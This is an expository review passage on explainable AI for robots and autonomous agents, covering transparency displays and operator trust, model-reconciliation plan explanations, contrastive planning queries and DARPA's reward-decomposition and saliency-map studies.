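Selkowitz and colleagues tested the display in an experiment that Chen and colleagues summarise in their 2018 review. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each person used four versions of the display, in varying order:

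| Version | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The robot's location, goal and resources, its view of the surroundings and the squad, and the strongest current influence on its reasoning |
| Levels 1 and 2 | The same, plus the main motive for its actions, such as saving time |
| Levels 1 to 3 | The same, plus the resources it expected to use and its expected time of arrival |
| Levels 1 to 3 with uncertainty | The same, plus halos around some icons to show how unsure the robot was |

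The experimenters then asked participants about the robot. With the levels 1 to 3 display, people understood the robot's reasoning better than with the levels 1 and 2 display. They also predicted its future state better and trusted it more than with either of the simpler displays. Their reported workload did not differ between the four displays, although the fullest contained much more information.

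These effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% or 7% of the variation in understanding and prediction scores, and about 10% of the variation in trust. The halos brought no further benefit, and trust fell slightly when they appeared, though not significantly.

The summary reports no gain from adding the robot's motive alone, possibly because the simplest display already showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning. Predictions seem to have made the motive easier to understand. A soldier who sees that the robot is trying to save time learns more if she can also see the predicted time savings.

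### Choosing between an agent's plans

The trust ratings from the mule experiment do not show whether people's trust was well calibrated, because a high rating is good only if the system deserves it. Researchers can measure calibration by using a system that is sometimes wrong and counting how often people accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, did this with a program that proposed plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. College students played the operator. In each mission, the program recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the student decided which to use.

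Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the program showed only basic information about its plans, in another it added its reasoning, and in the remaining block it added both its reasoning and its predictions, including how uncertain they were. In three of the eight missions in each block, the program recommended the wrong plan because it lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent (a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state). A participant who always accepted the first recommendation would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

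The more the display showed, the better participants were at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Their trust in the program also rose. They took no longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which more transparency improved performance but required more time and effort.

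In a replication, Stowers and colleagues changed the layout slightly and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Operators again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload again did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond. Chen and colleagues think the operators spent the extra time reading. A few extra seconds could matter to someone under attack, though they may not matter when planning a patrol.

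Displaying uncertainty improved performance in this replication but not in the experiment with the robotic mule. The tasks may explain the difference. Operators choosing between two plans can use information about how uncertain each one is, whereas people who were mainly watching for threats had no such choice to make about the robot. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which also reports two studies based on the SAT model, found that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display added uncertainty.

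The mule's display gave people no way to answer the robot, so a soldier who saw that it was saving time couldn't tell it to save fuel instead. In 2018 Chen and colleagues extended the SAT model so that the person also shares goals, reasoning and expectations with the system. They planned to add controls to the mule's display for changing the priority of the robot's constraints. For the planning program they suggested a chat box, which would require either a well-trained operator or a program that understands ordinary language well.

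### When reasons make operators less careful

The Army laboratory's work on RoboLeader, a program that helps an operator manage several robots, shows that adding reasons can also do harm. Earlier studies had found that RoboLeader reduced the operator's workload, but operators became complacent when it did most of the work, accepting its suggestions without checking them. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) investigated in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* whether showing RoboLeader's reasoning would prevent this.

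Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks. RoboLeader occasionally recommended a change of route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the information, for example that the fog report was an hour old.

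In one experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the new one. Those who saw the reason were less complacent and chose better routes than those who saw only the recommendation, and they did not report a higher workload. When RoboLeader also showed the age of the report, participants did about as badly as those who saw no reason, perhaps because it is hard to interpret an hour-old report of fog. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw the reason alone, so measuring only trust would have favored the two versions that led to worse decisions.

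In another experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons seemed to do more harm than good. They hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency, without helping anyone else to a comparable degree. Perhaps these people already had the facts they needed to compare the routes, and the reasons gave them an excuse not to. Chen and colleagues conclude in their review that the right amount of explanation depends on the operator and what she already knows.

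### Knowing when to ignore a scouting robot

If a robot is sometimes wrong, its explanations should help people recognise when it is. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested this with a simulated scouting robot, using funding from the Army laboratory. A participant and the robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot enters each building first, checks for gunmen and for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and declares the building safe or dangerous. The participant then decides whether to put on protective gear. Putting it on takes time, but entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team has to start again.

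The robot makes its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when sensors give only indirect evidence about the world. It assigns a probability b(s) to each possible state s of the building, such as "gunmen inside", and updates these probabilities with every sensor reading. It then calculates how each declaration would affect the participant's health and the time needed for the search, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. The probability that the participant will be injured without protective gear, for instance, is

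Σ b(s) × Pr(injury | s, no gear),

which adds up the risk of injury in every possible state, weighted by how likely the robot considers that state.

The explanations insert these quantities into prepared sentences. The robot can report what its sensors detected, how confident it is, how likely an injury is, or how often its camera misses a gunman. Unlike MIRIAM's reasons, this information comes from the calculation that produced the decision. The experiments used only the sensor readings and the confidence level, such as 78% confidence that a café was dangerous.

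Half of the robots were always right. The others had faulty cameras that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Their microphones still worked and could pick up a suspicious conversation, and this conflicting evidence lowered the robots' confidence when they were wrong.

The researchers recruited participants online and had each of them complete three missions with the same robot. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* analyses 140 people. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, report largely the same data for 202 people and add a version in which the robot described only its weapon sensor and its camera. These were the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

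| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

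The robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so a person who always obeyed it would have made the right decision in about 83% of cases. People who saw no explanation did worse. They doubted the robot but could not tell when to doubt it. People who saw a confidence level or readings from all three sensors did better than they would have by always obeying it.

The two-sensor explanation was accurate but did not help. Participants could learn from it that the camera was unreliable, but when the camera reported no gunmen, they still didn't know whether to put on the gear. The microphone gave them a second source of evidence about gunmen. To improve decisions, an explanation therefore has to do more than reveal a weakness.

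When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference. Even then, people followed its recommendations only about 90% of the time. The results may also be biased, because the larger analysis excluded 18 people who had skipped questions or left early, all from groups that received explanations. Those who remained in these groups may have been more patient than the participants who saw no explanations.

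People trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one if it gave its confidence level (6.15 against 6.18). This looks like poor calibration, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot that reveals when it is unsure is more useful than one that doesn't. The questionnaire can't show which interpretation is right, because people may have been rating the robot's accuracy or its usefulness.

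A later experiment provides better evidence about calibration. For *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 students at an American military college. Each student completed eight missions with eight versions of the robot, which was wrong about 3 of the 15 buildings in every mission. Half the versions gave a confidence level.

With it, the students followed fewer of the robot's recommendations (78.9% rather than 89.3%) but made the right decision more often (85.1% of the time rather than 69%). Wang and colleagues note that 78.9% is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. The match alone would not prove that trust was well calibrated, since someone who followed 80% of the recommendations at random would be right only 68% of the time. The rise in correct decisions shows that the students were better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

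Some versions of the robot admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. Doing so had no significant effect on the students' trust or decisions, which suggests that a warning before a mistake was more useful to them than an apology afterwards.

The students also felt they understood the robot better when it gave its confidence level, and their average rating rose from 2.75 to 3.65 out of 7. Nobody had checked such ratings in the earlier experiments, so this time the researchers asked the students which parts of the robot needed repair. About 41% of the answers were right when the robot had given no explanation, but only about 28% when it had given its confidence level. The students could use the confidence level to decide when to put on protective gear, but not to work out which sensor had failed, and they may have stopped looking for the fault because they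 no longer needed to find it.

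## A rescue robot that corrects its supervisor's picture of the situation

The scouting robot's explanations helped people notice when the robot was wrong, but sometimes the supervisor is wrong instead. Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while its supervisor directs it from outside, using a floor plan drawn before the damage. The robot finds rubble in a short corridor shown on her plan and takes a longer one. She doesn't know about the rubble, so the robot's sensible choice looks like an error to her.

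Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the robot explain such a plan by telling the supervisor which of her beliefs to change, an approach they call model reconciliation. Most earlier planning programs justified their plans from their own information alone, as if the listener shared it.

### The robot's model and the supervisor's model

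An automated planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It describes each situation, or state, as a list of facts, such as "the robot is in the lobby" and "corridor A is clear". Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest cost. The starting state, the goal and the available actions together form the planner's model.

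The robot plans with its own model, M_R. The supervisor judges the plan by what she believes about the robot and its surroundings, which Chakraborti and colleagues represent as a second planning model, M_H. The robot's plan π may be optimal in M_R but look wasteful or impossible in M_H.

An explanation E is a set of changes to M_H. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the supervisor's model after the changes:

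C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

C is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every change must also agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could persuade people with explanations that are false according to its own model.

### Finding the shortest explanation

In the damaged building, the supervisor believes that corridor A has a path cost of 5, corridor C 8 and corridor B 9. The robot takes B because it knows that A and C are blocked. It also knows that a door elsewhere is locked. To find the shortest complete explanation, the planner tries single changes to the supervisor's model, then pairs, then larger sets.

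| What the robot tells her | Cheapest route in her updated model | Does B look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, at 5 | No |
| The door is locked | A, at 5 | No |
| C is blocked | A, at 5 | No |
| A is blocked | C, at 8 | No |
| A and C are blocked | B, at 9 | Yes |

The last row is the minimally complete explanation. The robot could report all three differences, but the door doesn't affect its choice. If it reported only differences about its own route, it would have nothing to report, because B is the same in both models. To save time, the search first tries changes that affect the robot's plan or the plan the supervisor would currently prefer.

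A minimal explanation can stop working when the supervisor learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with the Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A supervisor who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before it drives. The minimal explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate step and the plan will look wrong again.

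A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever other differences the supervisor later learns about between her model and the robot's. For the Fetch, the shortest one contains two facts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. To find such an explanation, the planner starts from the robot's model, as if the supervisor knew everything in it, and searches for the largest set of facts the robot can leave out without the plan looking wrong if she later learns some of them. In the building, the robot can leave out only the locked door, so the minimal and monotonic explanations are the same.

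Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, after randomly deleting parts of the simulated human's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the robot's model and the human's, minimal explanations needed two or three facts and monotonic ones three to five. In freight problems with five differences, both needed four or five facts, so the minimal explanations were little or no shorter.

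The searches can also be slow, because each step may require solving a new planning problem. In another test, on block stacking, finding a minimal explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten. A faster version skips the check for optimality. It accepts an explanation if the robot's plan works, each step of the plan serves a purpose, and either the plan looks more efficient than before or the plan the supervisor expected no longer works. In the damaged building, this version would stop at "A is blocked", and the supervisor would still wonder about C.

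### Tests with a mock rescue mission

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied whether people explain plans this way and whether they understand such explanations. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw a true map with the planned route next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to show that the route was correct and optimal.

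Twelve participants received only these instructions, and they mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but they did not prefer them when the maps were small and they had plenty of time. Many in the first group were also unsure that correcting the map was enough, and added written comments. Some participants compared the route with particular alternatives or worked out the costs.

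In the other study, 27 people played the supervisor. Each looked at 12 maps and decided whether the robot's route was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The explanation contained every difference between the maps, the minimal set of differences, or only those that concerned actions in the plan. Participants could earn up to $10 on top of their $10 payment.

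Participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to judge the route correctly. But when the robot gave every difference or the minimal set, the route was always optimal, so a participant who simply believed the robot would have been right. The maps where the explanation covered only the plan's actions provide better evidence. On a few of these, the explanation showed that the route would work but not that it was optimal, and participants generally recognised this.

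Most participants found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more. But the robot never proposed a route that would fail, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed one. The robot also had an exact copy of each participant's map.

### Choosing a plan that needs less explanation

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the supervisor expects. Researchers call a plan explicable if it works in the robot's model and is optimal, or close to it, in hers. Such a plan may cost the robot a lot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, therefore let the planner weigh the extra cost against the length of the explanation. It chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

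|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)).

The first term is the number of facts the robot has to explain. The second is how much more the plan costs than the robot's optimal plan, multiplied by a weight α that the designer sets.

They demonstrated this with a rescue robot whose supervisor expected it to use a path that was now blocked. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another passage and had to explain only that the expected path was blocked. With a higher α, it avoided clearing rubble by using an opening that the collapse had created, but it had to report both the blocked path and two newly passable stretches.

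The study with 27 participants included plans of these kinds, and their average costs and explanation lengths show how the weight affects the choice of plan. The last three columns apply the formula to those averages, and the lowest value in each column marks the preferred plan.

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Facts to explain | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's optimal plan | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
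| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4.0 |
| Plan the supervisor expects | 16 | 0 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The compromise costs 3 more than the robot's optimal plan and needs one fact. If α = 0.3, for example, its value is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, lower than 2.5 for the optimal plan and 3.15 for the plan the supervisor expects.

Participants asked for explanations much less often when the route was optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. Their method assumes that people can find the best route as well as the planner can. The compromise plans needed shorter explanations than the robot's optimal plans but prompted about as many requests, because both looked suboptimal on the participants' maps.

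An explicable plan also leaves the supervisor's errors uncorrected. If she later sends a rescue team into the building, she may need to know about a blocked corridor or a locked door that didn't affect the robot's route. The formula does not include this benefit of explaining more.

### When the robot does not know what she believes

All these methods need the supervisor's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot has no direct access to it and would have to learn it, but they assume it is available to concentrate on the explanations. But if the robot wrongly thinks the supervisor has heard about corridor C, it will tell her only about A, and she will ask why it didn't take C.

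When the robot is unsure what its supervisor believes, it can give an explanation that works for several models she might have. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 method for doing this. In the damaged building, a robot that is unsure whether she knows about C would mention both blockages. The less it knows about her beliefs, the more it has to say, until it is reporting nearly everything.

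Even a robot that knows its supervisor's model may have to choose between several explanations of the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value such explanations differently, although they are equivalent in the theory.

### Letting the supervisor propose an alternative

A supervisor who asks "Why not corridor C?" shows which route she expected, so the robot has less to guess. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) suggests answering such contrastive questions by planning again with the user's alternative and comparing the results. If the planner finds no plan through corridor C, or only a worse one, the robot can give that as its reason.

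In one example, two simulated rovers have to analyse rock and soil and photograph an object. The original plan takes 53 time units, and Rover0 collects the rock sample. The user asks why Rover1 doesn't collect it. The planner removes Rover0's option to collect the sample and plans again. The new plan takes 63 units.

Rover1 now does all the work, so the user asks why. When Fox and colleagues require the plan to use Rover0, the planner adds a pointless drive. Rover1 does everything because Rover0 can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the camera needed for the photograph. Planning again showed that the alternatives were no better, but not why. Model reconciliation can identify the missing facts, but it requires a model of what the user believes.

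Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed the approach further in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They showed 15 people plans for three scenarios, collected 168 questions and classified 151 of them as contrastive. In the largest group, of 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, which is close to a plain "why?". People who watched household robots in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues cared less about such questions, but they were not examining a plan.

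Their program turns a question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, finds a new plan and shows it beside the original. The user can then add further constraints. For 86 of 840 computer-generated test questions, the planner failed to find a new plan in the time allowed. The median extra wait for a first plan was under four seconds on each of the problems they report.

Some of the new plans were better than the originals. Planners often can't find the optimal plan for a hard problem in the time available, so a sceptical question can expose a weakness in the plan. Model reconciliation can't explain a suboptimal plan, because even a supervisor who knew everything the robot knew could find a better one.

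Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner agree on the goal and the objects, and essentially agree on the starting situation and what each action does, so they concentrate on differences in constraints and preferences. The supervisor with the outdated floor plan disagrees with the robot about the starting situation, so she would learn from their method that no route through C exists, but not necessarily that rubble is blocking it.

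### Reporting a change during the mission

The robot may discover a change before anyone asks about its plan. Fox and colleagues describe software that checks whether such a change matters. It lists the fixed facts that the plan's actions depend on, such as which points have a clear path between them. If new information contradicts one of these facts, the software alerts the planner.

In one example, an underwater vehicle is at an inspection point at about time 215 when it detects that there is no path between waypoints 32 and 36. Its plan requires it to take that path at about time 401. The software can therefore report which fact has changed and which later action has become impossible, well before the vehicle gets there.

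This avoids bothering the supervisor with changes that don't affect the plan. But the list contains only what the current plan needs, so a newly opened shortcut would not trigger an alert. A change can also leave the plan workable but make it look wrong to the supervisor, and then the robot also needs model reconciliation. When the supervisor learns of a change first, the supervisor has to tell the robot.

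### Estimating the difference with language models

The original form of model reconciliation assumes the robot is right. If its camera mistakes a shadow for rubble, the robot will explain its detour and replace the supervisor's correct belief with a false one. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which either side can correct the other.

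The conversation starts when the person interrupts, or when she does something the robot did not predict and it asks her why. A language model infers from her reply which fact would resolve the disagreement and whether she or the robot lacks it. If the robot lacks it, the system updates the robot's planning model. If she lacks it, the robot tells her and asks her to repeat it in her own words. Moorman and colleagues planned to test this with people and a robot preparing a dinner party, but reported no results. The people and the robot would both start with correct but incomplete information, so the test would not cover a robot with a false belief.

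Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a robotic arm on a wheelchair. It doesn't need a full model of the user, because it infers the relevant belief from her question. If she asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches her words to "green mug" in the robot's records. The system then checks four things:

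1. whether the robot knows this kind of object at all;
2. whether it can in fact carry out the action, in which case there is no disagreement;
3. whether it has detected the object in the room;
4. whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action, or the robot has never learned it.

The answer identifies the point where the check failed. The user can then contradict the robot, for example by saying that the microwave is open when the robot's records list it as closed. The system changes the record, and the robot can offer the action again. If the robot has not detected an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view.

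Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It explained undetected objects correctly in every run and unmet preconditions in 79% of runs. Its suggestions for finding an object were right in 78%. Many errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a list that explained such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%. A model given only the camera image and the question, without the robot's records, did considerably worse.

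One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that produced them, and there was no user study. The system can explain why a single action is unavailable but not why a whole plan is optimal, so it could not yet justify the rescue robot's choice of corridor B. When the user disputes a precondition, the system accepts her word and overwrites the record. This helps if the robot's perception has failed, but if she is mistaken, the robot will act on her error.

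## Game-playing agents and cars in DARPA's explainable AI programme

The planners that explained routes through a damaged building used lists of facts and actions, which a program can search for reasons. Many newer controllers are neural networks, which contain no such lists. They turn inputs such as camera images into outputs such as steering commands through long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in these calculations, and usually no single number stands for a goal, a rule or a red light. The system still has a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, but nobody can read that policy from the numbers.

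In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited researchers to make such systems explain themselves.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals attributed the problem partly to AI's success, Defense One reported in *New project wants AI to explain itself*. Older programs reasoned in steps that people could follow, but the new methods worked better.

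Gunning's briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed six questions that users ask. Two are about a single decision: why the system did one thing, and why it didn't do something else. The other four are about the system in general: when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. The explanations were for people who depend on a system's decisions, not for the engineers who build it.

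The programme was split evenly between data analysis, such as picking out events in large collections of video, and autonomy. In Gunning's outline for autonomy, a simulated drone would learn to carry out missions and explain its behaviour in an after-action review. Its operator would then decide which tasks to give it in future. Gunning wanted explanations of high-level decisions, not of how the drone controlled its motors.

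He also proposed ways to measure success. Users would rate how clear and useful the explanations were, predict what the system would do next, and perform a task with its help. Evaluators would also check whether users trusted the system appropriately. Helping users correct the system's errors counted only as "extra credit".

The programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list six teams that worked on autonomy. Most tested their methods on video games, driving simulators and virtual robots. Only the team at the Palo Alto Research Center used the kind of drone simulator Gunning had described.

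### Separating the rewards

Oregon State University's team worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. If a supervisor asks why the agent turned left, these values show only, for example, that left scored 5 and right 0.

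Designers usually build the reward from several parts, such as points for damaging an enemy and penalties for damaging a friend, and add them up before the agent receives them. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. The agent learns one value Q_c for each kind of reward c and adds these values only when it chooses:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

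To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, the program subtracts b's value from a's for each kind of reward. A positive difference is a gain from choosing a, and a negative one is a loss. Unlike Debrief, which explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions, this method can explain why the agent preferred its choice to any alternative the user names.

Suppose a delivery drone has to choose between a route through a valley and one over a ridge, and has learned these values:

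| Kind of reward | Valley | Ridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Saved battery | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Noise over houses | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Risk of collision | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Loss of radio contact | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **0** | **+5** |

The drone takes the valley. A supervisor could read all five differences here, but a system with twenty kinds of reward would overwhelm her. The Oregon State team therefore defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses, and the smallest set of losses that makes every one of those gains necessary. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the full definition, which works as follows for the drone:

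1. Add up the losses: 4 + 1 = 5.
2. Take gains, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the losses. The gain of 6 for fast delivery is enough by itself.
3. Leave out the smallest of the chosen gains and add up the rest. Only one gain was chosen, so the sum is 0.
4. Find the smallest set of losses that exceeds this sum. One loss is enough, and the definition prefers the larger one, the 4 for collision risk.

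The drone can therefore explain that the valley is faster and that this outweighs the higher risk of collision. If the gain for speed were 4 instead of 6, it would no longer outweigh the losses, so the explanation would have to include the saved battery as well (4 + 3 = 7). It would also have to mention both losses, because the loss of 4 alone does not exceed the gain of 4 for speed.

Short explanations are often possible. Erwig and colleagues tested the method on an agent that collected fruit on a grid while avoiding random lightning. The agent had nine kinds of reward, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single kind was enough to justify the agent's choice.

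The short version can still leave out something the supervisor cares about. If she needs a live picture from the drone's camera, the small loss of radio contact may matter more to her than the time saved. The full list would also show her how the designers' priorities affected the choice. If they set the penalty for collisions too low, she can see that the drone is taking a risk she would not accept. However, the list doesn't show her what in the valley makes a collision more likely.

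### When the values are wrong

These explanations are faithful in one respect, since the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers the explanation shows. But the numbers are predictions, and the way an agent learns them can make them misleading.

After each step, the agent adjusts the value for each kind of reward towards the reward it has just received plus what it expects to receive later. What it expects depends on what it will do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three assumptions about this:

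- An older method assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that one kind of reward. The value for gold then assumes that the agent will go for the gold, and the value for treasure assumes that it will go for the treasure, even if it can't do both.
- Another method uses the agent's behaviour during training, which includes random moves that it makes to explore.
- Their own method first finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every kind of reward on the assumption that the agent will take this action.

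They tried all three in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. With the older method, an agent next to the treasure kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would end the game, and the separate values showed that the agent favoured waiting because they predicted it would get both the treasure and some gold later. This explanation helped experts find a fault in the learning method.

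Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their method learns the correct values if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every situation often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, which most practical systems need, although the networks in the grid world came close to the correct values.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They ran the experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% of the participants had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games.

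The agent controlled a tank in a simple game. Each turn, it had to attack something, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town, in one of the four quadrants around it. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its friends suffered damage. It had learned six kinds of reward over 30,000 games.

Four groups of participants saw the agent's moves. One group also saw bars showing the value of each kind of reward for each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. A third group saw both the bars and the maps, and a control group saw neither.

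The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%. The more the change affected the network's output, the brighter the object appeared on the map. Debrief's reruns were similar, but they checked whether the pilot's choice changed, while the maps showed how much the value of one kind of reward changed. So an object could be bright on a map without affecting which target the agent chose.

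For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which target the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not. Saliency maps had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance. The two kinds of explanation also seemed to draw attention to different things:

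| What participants noticed about the agent | Participants who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future points as well as immediate ones | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it has no reason to expect | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to be destroyed | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

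Since two of the four groups saw each kind of explanation, 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 are not far from what chance would produce. The unexpected penalties are more interesting because they were a real flaw. The agent had learned its values from its behaviour in training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. After training, its values still included penalties for such attacks, although it now attacked friends only when it had no other option. Participants could not have seen this flaw by watching the agent play.

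### Better descriptions without better predictions

Langley and colleagues had suggested judging explanations by whether people can predict what an agent will do in new situations. In the Oregon State experiment, no display was consistently the best on this test, and participants' predictions did not improve with practice.

At least 75% of the control group correctly predicted four of the 14 decisions, so these needed little explanation. Other decisions were counterintuitive. The agent once attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friend, and 77% of participants got this wrong. When it chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than chance.

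At three other decisions, the people who saw both displays made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. Some control participants guessed this simple rule, while people with both displays tried to combine everything they had seen and settled on a more complicated one. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

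The results may partly reflect the timing of the explanations. Participants predicted each decision before they saw the explanation for it, so they had to generalise from earlier explanations. That makes the test demanding, but a supervisor deciding whether to send a drone on its next mission has to do the same.

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its game. They built another agent that predicts how a match will develop. It plays a game based on StarCraft II, in which two players buy units and send them into battle every 30 seconds. Before each purchase, the agent works through a tree of possible actions and the situations that may follow, and the user can explore this tree to see what it predicted.

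In a study of 22 students, the researchers compared this agent's explanations with those of an agent that made no such predictions. They counted the statements in which students drew on the explanations to discuss an agent's reasoning. The students who saw the predictions made 48 such statements and the others made 20. But the tree also gave the first group more to talk about, so the count does not prove that they understood the agent better.

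The team then changed how people used the explanations by adapting the US Army's after-action review, which Full Spectrum Command had also used for its simulated soldiers. Participants first wrote down what they thought should happen in the next few rounds. After watching the rounds, they described what had happened, why it had happened, and what they would change. In a later experiment, everyone had the same explanations but only some people followed this procedure. Those who did found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning, and fewer of the flaws they reported were false alarms. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on what the supervisor does before reading it.

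### Tying a car's reasons to what its controller used

A car has no score that a passenger would recognise, and its network may have learned by imitating human drivers instead of collecting rewards. DARPA also funded a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that generated sentences explaining such a car's actions, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes rationalisations, which justify the car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the controller that produced the behaviour.

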